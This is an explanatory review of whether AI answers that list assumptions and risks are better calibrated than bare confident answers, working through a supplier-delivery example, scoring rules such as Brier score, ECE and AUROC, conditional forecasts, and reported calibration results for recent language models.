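# Are AI answers that state assumptions and risks better calibrated than single confident answers?

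## The two kinds of answer and the three questions they raise

A large language model is a program, trained on a lot of text, that answers questions in ordinary prose. People increasingly ask these models about things nobody can check yet, such as whether a treatment will work or a project will finish on time. The model can give only its conclusion, or it can also state what the conclusion depends on and how it might turn out wrong. Which kind of answer is better depends largely on calibration, which is how closely the confidence of the answers matches how often they are right.

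By default, models mostly give a single answer without stating assumptions or risks. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put 142 factual questions to five models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Of the 471 replies that did answer, only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption about the missing detail or noted that it was missing. Across both versions, three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers, which probably discouraged caveats, so these figures may slightly overstate how often models omit them by default.

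Developers say they want fuller answers. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of errors. OpenAI's description of the document says it also wants its models to "clarify assumptions and uncertain details".

### One question, three replies

Suppose a firm needs a part by 1 March. Its buyer asks a model whether the supplier will deliver by then, because she has to decide whether to pay for a backup order. Here are three replies she might get:

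| Format | Reply |
|---|---|
| Single answer | Yes. |
| Single answer with a stated confidence | Yes, 90%. |
| Structured answer | Yes, 90%. Assumption: customs clears the shipment within five days. Risk: a strike is possible. |

A *single answer* gives one answer or recommendation, with no assumptions, risks or alternatives. It is still a single answer if it includes a probability such as "90%". A *structured answer* gives an answer and lists its assumptions, risks or alternatives in separate parts. An alternative here might be "if not by 1 March, then probably by 8 March". A structured answer doesn't need a probability, so a reply that mentioned customs and the strike but gave no percentage would still count as one.

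### What the terms mean

An *assumption* is something the answer takes to be true that would change the answer if it were false. Customs clearance qualifies because, if it takes three weeks, the answer may well change from "yes" to "no". This test comes from *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a report for the US Army. The report defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organization's plans, and calls it important if its negation would lead to significant changes in those plans.

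Many assumptions pass that test but aren't worth listing. The "yes" also depends on the supplier staying in business until March, which is hardly in doubt for an established company. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar therefore looks for assumptions that are both "load-bearing" and "vulnerable". In his example, a dinner for two depends on the other person being able to come, but that assumption is much more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday.

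A *risk* is a stated way the answer could be wrong or the advice could fail. Assumptions and risks overlap, since the assumption "customs clears the shipment within five days" can be restated as the risk "customs may take longer than five days". With either wording, the reader can't tell whether the 90% already allows for a customs delay, and that affects how to score the answer.

*Stated confidence* is the probability of being right that a model writes in its reply. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) obtained it by asking models for a number between 0 and 1. Stated confidence is easily confused with the probability that a model assigns internally to the words of its answer, which users don't normally see, and with how solid the grounds for a judgment are. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules for written analysis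 across the US intelligence agencies, analysts may not combine the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgment in one sentence. The 90% is a likelihood that could be based on five years of shipping records or on very little, and the buyer can't tell which from the number.

A model has good *calibration* when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. One delivery can't show whether a model is calibrated. If the part arrives on 3 March, this may be the one time in ten that a 90% answer should fail. The buyer would have to collect many answers given at 90% and check whether about nine in ten came true. A model shows *overconfidence* when its average confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right, as when it gives 90% for every supplier but only three quarters deliver on time. Michael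 and colleagues found overconfidence in the eleven models they tested, which averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Suppose four in five suppliers deliver on time and the model answers "Yes, 80%" for each. Its calibration is perfect, but the buyer can't tell which suppliers are likely to be late. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has zero calibration error but gives right and wrong answers identical scores. A model can also discriminate well and be poorly calibrated. It might give 99% for each delivery that arrives on time and 95% for each one that doesn't, which separates the two groups perfectly but is far too confident about the late ones.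 *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) concludes from a similar pair of cases that researchers have to measure both properties.

The distinction matters a lot for structured answers, because thinking about risks may lower every confidence estimate by about the same amount. That would reduce overconfidence without giving the buyer any new information about this particular supplier. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in one of three models told to look for bugs before judging a piece of code. That model's confidence fell about equally for code that worked and code that didn't.

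### Several differences at once

The structured answer in the table differs from the bare "Yes" in more than structure. It is many times longer and contains a number and a hedge ("a strike is possible"). Other structured answers also offer alternatives. If buyers who see the structured answer make better choices, any of these differences could be the reason.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of stated certainty and length. They asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right after reading one of nine versions of its explanation. The versions combined three levels of certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", with three lengths. Less certain wording lowered people's confidence. Longer explanations raised it, but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.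 A structured answer is usually both longer and more hedged, so it could raise and lower confidence at the same time, and an experiment that found no overall effect might have missed two real effects that cancelled out. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people also react very differently to different phrasings of uncertainty, and treats percentages, category labels and worded hedges as separate designs to test.

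*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that tested added detail separately and together. It compared overall AI advice with three fuller versions: advice broken down by type of input, advice with explanations, and advice with both. Appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice, was 61.8% with the overall advice, 63.1% with the breakdown, 63.9% with explanations and 66.9% with both. This modest gain came from people agreeing with the AI more often, and they got no better at spotting bad advice. The AI was right in 75% of cases, so someone who always followed it would have scored 75%.

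Writing the list may also change the answer. A model that has just described a possible strike might lower its forecast from 90% to 70%, or switch to "no", and the two formats would then no longer present the same forecast. This change is part of what a test of the model should measure, but it would confound a test of readers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) avoided this problem in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* by showing every group the same response text and varying only the display of uncertainty.

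### Three separate questions

"Is the structured answer better?" could mean any of the following:

- **Is the model's confidence accurate?** Testing this takes many answers and a record of what happened. It doesn't take any readers.
- **Are the listed assumptions and risks the ones that matter?** Here the firm would need to know why its late deliveries were late.
- **Do the people who read the answer believe and decide better?** Only an experiment with people can show this, and belief and decision need separate measurements.

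A good grasp of the risks does not guarantee accurate confidence, and accurate confidence can still lead to bad decisions.

A model can state accurate confidence and still give a poor list of risks. It could base its 90% on how often the supplier has delivered on time, then add customs and strikes because texts about shipping usually mention them. If this supplier's late deliveries nearly all come from shortages of raw material, the list is useless even though the number is fine. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that confidence expressed in words may reflect learned rhetoric rather than the model's internal uncertainty. A list of risks seems at least as prone to that problem as a number. A model could just as well name exactly the right risks and give a number that is much too high.

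Even when a model's confidence is accurate, the reader's belief may not be. Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6, so most of the information in the models' confidence didn't reach them. Printing the confidence as a number might not solve this. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* cautions that users may trust a precise figure too much even when calibration is good on average. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues more broadly that calibration is often not enough to reveal the danger of *overreliance*, which means following AI advice when it is wrong.

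More accurate beliefs don't always lead to better decisions either. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' reliability better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to pick a better one. The buyer is arguably in a stronger position, because if she learns that the "yes" is doubtful, she can place the backup order without knowing anything about customs.

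The quality of readers' decisions is a poor guide to the quality of the answer they read, because good decisions can follow even from bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some physicians saw a single treatment recommended by an AI system. If they had always followed it, 31.8% of their decisions would have been optimal, as rated by an expert panel. In fact 56.3% were optimal, partly because the physicians turned weak recommendations into better plans.

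### Why structure might help, and why it might not

Much of the hope for structured answers comes from professions that already write this way. ODNI requires analysts to state any assumption that serves as the "linchpin" of an argument, explain what follows if it is wrong, and assess plausible alternatives. PHIA, which sets standards for British intelligence assessment, wants analysts to separate judgments based on information from those based only on assumptions.

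A stated assumption gives the buyer something to act on, which "90%" does not. If she reads that "customs must clear the shipment within five days", she has a reason to phone the customs broker and a date after which she should start to worry. A colleague who looks at the list may also remember that the supplier's factory closes for a week in February. Dewar reports that some of the most critical hidden assumptions come to light this way, when a fresh reader notices what the planners left out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly objects that bare numbers don't show why the model is uncertain, and cites fact-checking research in which people found explanations of uncertainty more helpful than a verdict and a number alone. People finding explanations helpful is weaker evidence, though, than people making better decisions with them.

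Listing risks might also improve the model's own judgment. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tests, a model gave a programming task a 45% chance of success before anyone had attempted it, and identified the main risk as finding the exact name of an internal browser setting. The same model gave 82% after seeing a plausible-looking solution that in fact failed. This is a single case, and the two estimates came at different stages of the work, so the better estimate can't be attributed entirely to naming the risk.

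Long professional use doesn't show that the practice works. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that the American standards assume that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove their own method works, and they judge it by whether planners find it useful. Dewar adds that no planner can identify every way a plan could fail. A buyer who sees two risks listed, customs and strikes, may think they are the only ones.

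Extra detail in an answer can also lead people to check it less. Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 people answer hard medical questions with a model's help. Those who saw a separate uncertainty figure for each step of the reasoning did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided, and their answers were not reliably more accurate.

The sepsis experiment gives little support for offering alternatives. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider made optimal choices 47.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those who saw one recommendation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who saw a list of options to avoid did significantly worse than the single-recommendation group, at 42.9%. No format produced significantly better decisions than the physicians made unaided. None of these formats listed assumptions or risks, so the experiment covers only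 part of what a structured answer can contain. Still, the physicians' comments suggest how more content could make decisions harder. One who had seen several options wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

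## How to score a stated confidence and an answer that rests on assumptions

Scoring a stated confidence requires knowing the probability the model gave and whether its answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) write in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to test models, can already supply both. But they found no calibration figures in the technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

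Suppose the buyer has asked a model about twenty deliveries and now knows how each one turned out:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 70% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The model was right 14 times out of 20, or 70%, but its average confidence was 80%, so it was overconfident. The buyer can score its performance in several ways, which sometimes give conflicting results.

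### Brier score, calibration error and AUROC

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. At 70%, they add 0.09 and 0.49. The twenty answers add up to 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.09 + 5 × 0.49 = 3.80, and dividing by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.19. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

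The squaring matters because simpler rules reward exaggeration. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives the example of a rule in which a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to what happened. If she thinks a delivery is 80% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she claims 100%, it rises to 0.80. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, she can expect 0.16 if she says 80% and 0.20 if she claims 100%, so she does better by stating what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

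Brier scores from different papers aren't always comparable. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) adds up the squared differences for every answer option, so its scores run from 0 to 2. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over four options gets 0.75. On a yes/no question, this version gives double the figures above.

The Brier score encourages a model to state its confidence honestly, but when the model chooses its own answer to an open question, the score doesn't encourage a good answer. Asked for the delivery date, a model could reply "3 July 1950, confidence 0%" and get a perfect score, because it gave a wrong date 0% confidence. Evaluators can address this by reporting accuracy alongside the Brier score or by setting the possible outcomes in advance, for instance by asking every model for the probability of delivery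 by 1 March.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

The buyer's 90% group has no gap and the 70% group has a gap of 20 points, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The ECE can depend heavily on how one groups the answers. Suppose instead that the 90% answers had been right 70% of the time and the 70% answers 90% of the time. The ECE would be 0.20 with two groups but zero with all twenty answers in one group, because average confidence and accuracy would both be 80%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of groups. The medical study uses fifteen, for example, while *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026)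 uses ten.

*AUROC* measures discrimination. The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) has a simpler explanation. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you would win:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

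The buyer has 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, which make 84 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 5, and 34 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (45 + 17) ÷ 84 = 0.74, compared with 0.5 for chance.

AUROC needs only a ranking of answers by confidence, so it can score verbal hedges as well as percentages. Sadi and colleagues used it to score the hedges that models add unprompted, such as "I think". Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but models hedged so rarely that the AUROC was only 0.56.

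### Calibrated and useless

If a model's overall accuracy is known to be 70%, it can attach 70% confidence to every answer. The table compares that strategy with the buyer's original model and with a version of the original whose 70% confidence ratings are lowered to 50%, the share of those answers that were right.

| Confidence the model states | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 70% (original) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
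| 70% every time | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 50% (corrected) | 0.17 | 0 | 0.74 |

The constant 70% gets a perfect ECE and might help the buyer decide how much spare stock to hold, but she can't use it to decide which deliveries need a backup order. The original model is overconfident but still has the better Brier score, because its 90% answers are correct more often than its 70% ones.

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* notes that the Brier score splits into a part for calibration and a part for refinement, which depends on how well the model sorts right answers from wrong ones. Here the original's score of 0.19 consists of 0.02 for miscalibration and 0.17 for refinement. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's confidence with a formula fitted to its past record, can remove only the 0.02.

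A comparison of single and structured answers should therefore report all three scores. For example, lowering every confidence by the same amount can improve ECE a lot without changing AUROC.

### Scoring "yes, 90%, if customs clears in time"

The structured answer from the first section was "Yes, 90%", with the assumption that customs clears the shipment within five days. Suppose the 90% applies only if that assumption holds, the chance that it holds is 70%, and the part has a 30% chance of arriving on time if it doesn't. The overall probability of delivery by 1 March is then:

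0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72

Now imagine many such deliveries, for which all these probabilities are correct. The expected Brier score depends on what the reader does with the answer:

| What the reader does | Working | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 90% at face value | 0.72 × 0.1² + 0.28 × 0.9² | 0.234 |
| Uses 72% | 0.72 × 0.28² + 0.28 × 0.72² | 0.202 |
| Checks customs first, then uses 90% or 30% | 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) + 0.3 × (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) | 0.126 |

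A reader who takes the 90% at face value scores only slightly better than someone who says 50% every time. The model's 90% is exactly right if customs clears in time, but the reader has ignored that condition and is now overconfident by 18 points. Their penalty is 0.18², or about 0.032, higher than if they had used 72%.

The 72% forecast is calibrated, but it gives every delivery the same probability. A single answer of "Yes, 72%" would also have scored 0.202. By this measure, the structured answer is better than a well-calibrated single answer only if the reader uses the assumption, and it is worse if she ignores it.

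The score improves to 0.126 because the buyer finds out about customs before deciding. The remaining 0.126 comes from everything else that can delay a part. Crediting the model with that score would be misleading if the buyer cannot check customs, or if she only learns about it on 28 February, too late to order a backup.

More generally, checking an assumption improves the expected Brier score by q(1 − q)(a − b)², where q is the probability that the assumption holds, a is the probability of delivery if it does, and b is the probability if it doesn't. For customs, the improvement is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.076. Dewar's two tests for an assumption worth listing correspond to parts of this formula. An assumption is load-bearing when a and b are far apart, and vulnerable when q is well below 1. If late customs only cut the chance of delivery from 90% to 85%, checking would improve the buyer's expected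 score by only 0.0005, so the model could leave customs out.

All of this holds only if the 90% is conditional. If the model had already allowed for customs delays, 90% would be the overall probability, and a reader who multiplied it by 0.7 would get 63% and a worse score. The answer therefore has to state whether its probability is conditional or overall.

### Do a model's own numbers add up?

If a model gives all the parts, we can check whether its probabilities are consistent before anyone knows the outcome. For example, if it gives 90%, 70% and 30% as above but 85% when asked directly about delivery, its probabilities are inconsistent.

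Potash (2026) ran this check on seven models in *Latent Coherence*. From short sets of records, such as the inspection log of a faulty machine, each model estimated the probability of an event, of each possible hidden cause, and of the event given each cause. Every question was a separate call, so the model couldn't see its other answers. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimate of the event's probability differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points from the probability calculated from its other answers, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the question.

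The gaps are useful because they point to bad answers. Depending on the model, the average error of the direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on problems with a big gap as on problems with almost none. This is partly arithmetic, as Potash points out, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But a gap doesn't show which estimate to trust. In Gemini's most inconsistent cases, the sum of the parts was usually closer to the truth, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller average error. The buyer who gets 85% from one route and 72% from the other should probably ask more questions before averaging the two estimates.

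A model can also be perfectly consistent and wrong. The parts would still add up to 72% even if customs cleared only half of such shipments on time. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found that, among the models of that time, more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations above 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities. But adjusting a forecaster's probabilities to remove inconsistencies didn't make its forecasts more accurate. Consistency checks seem most useful as an early test for questions that won't resolve for years.

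### Answers that can never be wrong

If customs is slow and the part arrives late, the scorer has to decide whether "yes, 90%, if customs clears in time" was wrong. If the scorer counts the answer as wrong only when customs clears in time and the part is still late, it fails in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% of cases, although 28% of parts are late.

Each extra assumption adds a way to excuse a wrong answer. If an answer rests on five independent assumptions that are each 90% likely to hold, at least one fails in 41% of cases. At the extreme, "the part will arrive on time unless something delays it" is never wrong, but it doesn't help a buyer.

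Forecasting platforms have a partial solution. Metaculus annuls a conditional forecast, without scoring it, if the condition isn't met. It also annuls an ordinary question when events overturn one of its key assumptions. This is fair to forecasters because they all answer the same question under the same conditions. It would be much less fair for comparing models that choose their own assumptions. If the scorer voided every case with slow customs, the model's 90% would have an expected Brier score of 0.09. That is better than even the 0.126 of the reader who checks customs, because the least predictable deliveries have been excluded.

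A better repair is to ask for two forecasts, one if the condition holds and one if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a question about whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters put this at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and at 44% if it didn't. Once Bing's share is known, Metaculus voids the forecast whose condition wasn't met and scores the other. For the supplier, the model would have to say "90% if customs clears in time, 30% if not", and one of those figures would be scored whether or not customs cleared in time. Scoring the overall 72% on every delivery and reporting how many cases were void would also help.

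Voiding can distort the forecasts themselves. In a prediction market, people trade bets on an event and the price serves as a probability. *How I Learned to Stop Trusting Prediction Markets* advises readers never to cite a conditional market whose condition is unlikely, because skilled traders have little reason to correct a price when their bets will probably be void. The forecast can also influence the condition. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* imagines someone who will buy a virtual reality headset only if a market predicts that they'll be happy with it. A low price stops the purchase and voids the bets, so traders who expect regret have little to gain by betting on it, and the market is biased toward "yes".

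The buyer could create a similar problem in her own records, even though models don't trade. If she cancels the order whenever the model gives a low probability, she will never find out whether those low probabilities were right.

### Assumptions and risks without numbers

Most structured answers won't contain all the numbers in the supplier example. If the model says only "90%, assuming customs clears in time", the overall probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on how likely the assumption is and what happens if it fails. If we also know that customs clears in time 70% of the time, the overall probability is between 63% and 93%, which is still too wide a range to settle whether to pay for a backup.

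The simplest fix is to also ask for the overall probability of delivery, including the cases where assumptions fail. If the buyer wants the parts too, three numbers are enough: the chance that all the assumptions hold, the chance of delivery if they do, and the chance of delivery if at least one fails. Asking about every combination soon becomes impractical, since five assumptions have 32 combinations. Multiplying the assumptions' separate probabilities is often wrong because assumptions can fail together, as when one strike holds up both the port and the customs office.

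Risks without likelihoods are even harder to score. "A strike is possible" is true whether or not anyone strikes. A testable version needs an event, a date and a probability, as in "there is a 10% chance that dockworkers strike before 1 March, and if they do, the part has a 20% chance of arriving on time". Metaculus similarly rejects the question "When will the United States collapse?" as too ambiguous and suggests asking about the country's score in a particular published index instead.

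The Brier score also works for risks that have been given probabilities, but it should be compared with a baseline. If 5% of the listed risks come true, a model that gives every risk a 5% probability will score 0.0475. That is a much better score than the 0.19 for the buyer's twenty answers, even though the model hasn't distinguished one risk from another. The scorer should therefore measure how much a model improves on 0.0475, which will take many cases because so few of the risks will happen.

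### Being right by being less specific

A model can also reduce its risk of being wrong by making a vaguer claim. "The part will arrive in March" is safer than "the part will arrive by 1 March". Sometimes this is honest. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, point out that "probably March 10, 1879" leaves it unclear whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year. Answering "1879" shows that the doubt is about the day or month.

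*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) turns this into a procedure with a target accuracy. A small Llama 3 model answered each question 100 times, and GPT-4o grouped the answers by meaning. Starting from the most common answer, the procedure forms larger and larger sets by adding other answers, the most similar first. If the most common answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, then 2019 joins the set before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the answers inside it and excludes those outside. For example, if a model's answers for the largest US city are Los Angeles, New York and Chicago, the claim "a coastal city" covers the first two and excludes Chicago.

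Jiang and colleagues then decide how vague a claim should be. They use a separate set of questions with known answers to find what share of the 100 sampled answers the claim must cover to reach the target accuracy. This is a "conformal" method, one of a family of statistical methods that guarantee an error rate with a chosen probability. The guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, so it doesn't show that any particular claim is true, and it may not hold if the buyer's questions differ from those used to set the threshold.

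In one example, the model was asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born. Its most specific answer, Kiev, was wrong, and so was a vaguer claim about an important cultural city in the center or east of Ukraine. The claim became correct only when it dropped the region and placed the city somewhere in Ukraine. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, making claims less specific in this way let the small model score higher than GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% right. But the scoring accepted any relevant claim consistent with the true answer, and Jiang and colleagues found that the claims became steadily less informative as they became more accurate.

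So accuracy has the same weakness here as it does with assumptions: a vague enough answer is always right. A fair score has to count the information that is lost. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

Information = 1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) ÷ log(number of people in total)

Using counts from the database Wikidata, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. "Is a person" scores zero.

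Ellinger and Groh combine information and accuracy in one score. A wrong answer gets −1, "I don't know" gets 0, and a right answer gets up to 1 depending on how precise it is. For dates, their formula gives 1 for the correct day, about 0.54 for the correct year and 0.18 for the correct century. Under these rules, a model that is sure of the year should add the day only if it is at least 77% confident of it. Someone who minds errors less than the −1 penalty implies would want the day even at a lower confidence.

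Their results show why accuracy isn't enough. Cutting a small model's dates back to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75% and its score from −0.24 to 0.15, so the vaguer answers were a real improvement. For an even smaller model, the best cutoff was the century. That raised accuracy from 14% to 87%, but the score only reached 0.03, hardly better than saying "I don't know" every time.

Answers lose much less specificity if the model is vague only where it needs to be. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) split GPT-5.4's long answers into separate claims, and kept each claim, made it less specific or dropped it, depending on how well the evidence supported it. The share of supported claims rose from 92.3% to 98.7%, and the answers kept 94% of their specificity by the study's own measure, compared with 63% when whole answers were withheld. Deleting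 doubtful claims did almost as well as making them less specific, with an overall score of 0.902 against 0.913.

None of these measures accounts for what the reader needs to know. If the buyer's production line stops on 2 March, a 90% chance that the part arrives by 8 March is informative and well calibrated, but it doesn't help her decide what to do. Adding that the chance is 72% by 1 March gives her the number she needs, and she can score both forecasts when the part arrives.

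## How well calibrated single answers are

A structured answer has to do better than both a bare "Yes" and "Yes, 90%". How well calibrated that 90% is depends partly on how the buyer obtains it.

### Four ways to get a confidence

A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next one. If it can answer only "yes" or "no", its probability for "yes" can serve as its confidence. Token probabilities take no additional computation, but not every service provides them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that when a model reasons before answering, it usually commits to an answer while reasoning, which inflates the probability of the final words. These probabilities had the best AUROC of any method they tried (0.72), but an ECE of 0.36. A variant called P(True) shows the model its answer, asks whether it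 is correct, and uses the probability of the word "true" as the confidence.

The buyer can also ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. This works with any model and needs only one reply, but sometimes the percentage hardly varies. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's own device. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8% and was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47).

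A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Twenty samples take about twenty times as much computation as one, and someone has to decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. The method also misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

Comparing different models catches some of those mistakes. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) measure how far a model's answers differ in meaning from those of a few similar-sized models, and add this to a measure of how much the model's own answers differ from one another. According to MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, the combined score identified unreliable answers better than either measure alone across ten tasks, often with fewer queries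 than repeated sampling. Picking models from different companies worked better than more complicated ways of choosing them. The method works best when a question has one correct answer, and it can't catch a mistake that all the models share.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested several of these methods on the same multiple-choice questions. Averaged over six chat models, the ECE was 0.22 for token probabilities, 0.29 for P(True) and 0.61 for stated percentages. The comparison is a bit unfair to stated percentages because the models rated each of the four options separately, so they could give 90% to several at once, whereas token probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Work from 2023 had found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities in chat models.

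### How recent models score

Frontier models can look well calibrated, or even too modest, on easy questions. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models a quiz on reading charts, with 102 scored answers per model:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 90% | 96% |
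| Muse Spark 1.2 | 94% | 95% |
| Grok-4.6 | 89% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |

Sánchez also gave models harder questions about a folder of financial documents. When the folder included irrelevant files, accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%, and Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's good calibration on the chart quiz may therefore be due more to the quiz than to the model.

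Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) covers newer models, but it tests whether they decline to answer factual questions they would get wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that share was only 4%. A low share is a good sign, but it doesn't show that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

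Developers' own figures for this kind of error can change. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and, later the same day, as 2%. The figure for the model's predecessor also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs.

On hard exam questions, models are overconfident. In Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, models answer 2,500 expert-written questions and state their confidence in each answer. Its calibration error resembles ECE but uses the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46% of the questions right with an error of 51 points, GPT-5.4 Pro got 44% with an error of 38, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 36% with an error of 47. The most accurate model on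 the leaderboard got 55% right and still had an error of 39. The first models tested had errors above 80 with accuracy below 10%, so much of the improvement may come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. The exam somewhat exaggerates overconfidence because its makers kept only questions that several leading models of the time had answered incorrectly.

The largest gap between confidence and accuracy comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and had it try to settle them. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average 62% chance of success and solved nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would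 have scored by forecasting 50% every time.

Even so, the forecasts could help a mathematician decide which problems to try first. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and only 5 of the other 70. The result probably overstates the model's usual overconfidence, because a list of problems it rates as likely to be solved will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

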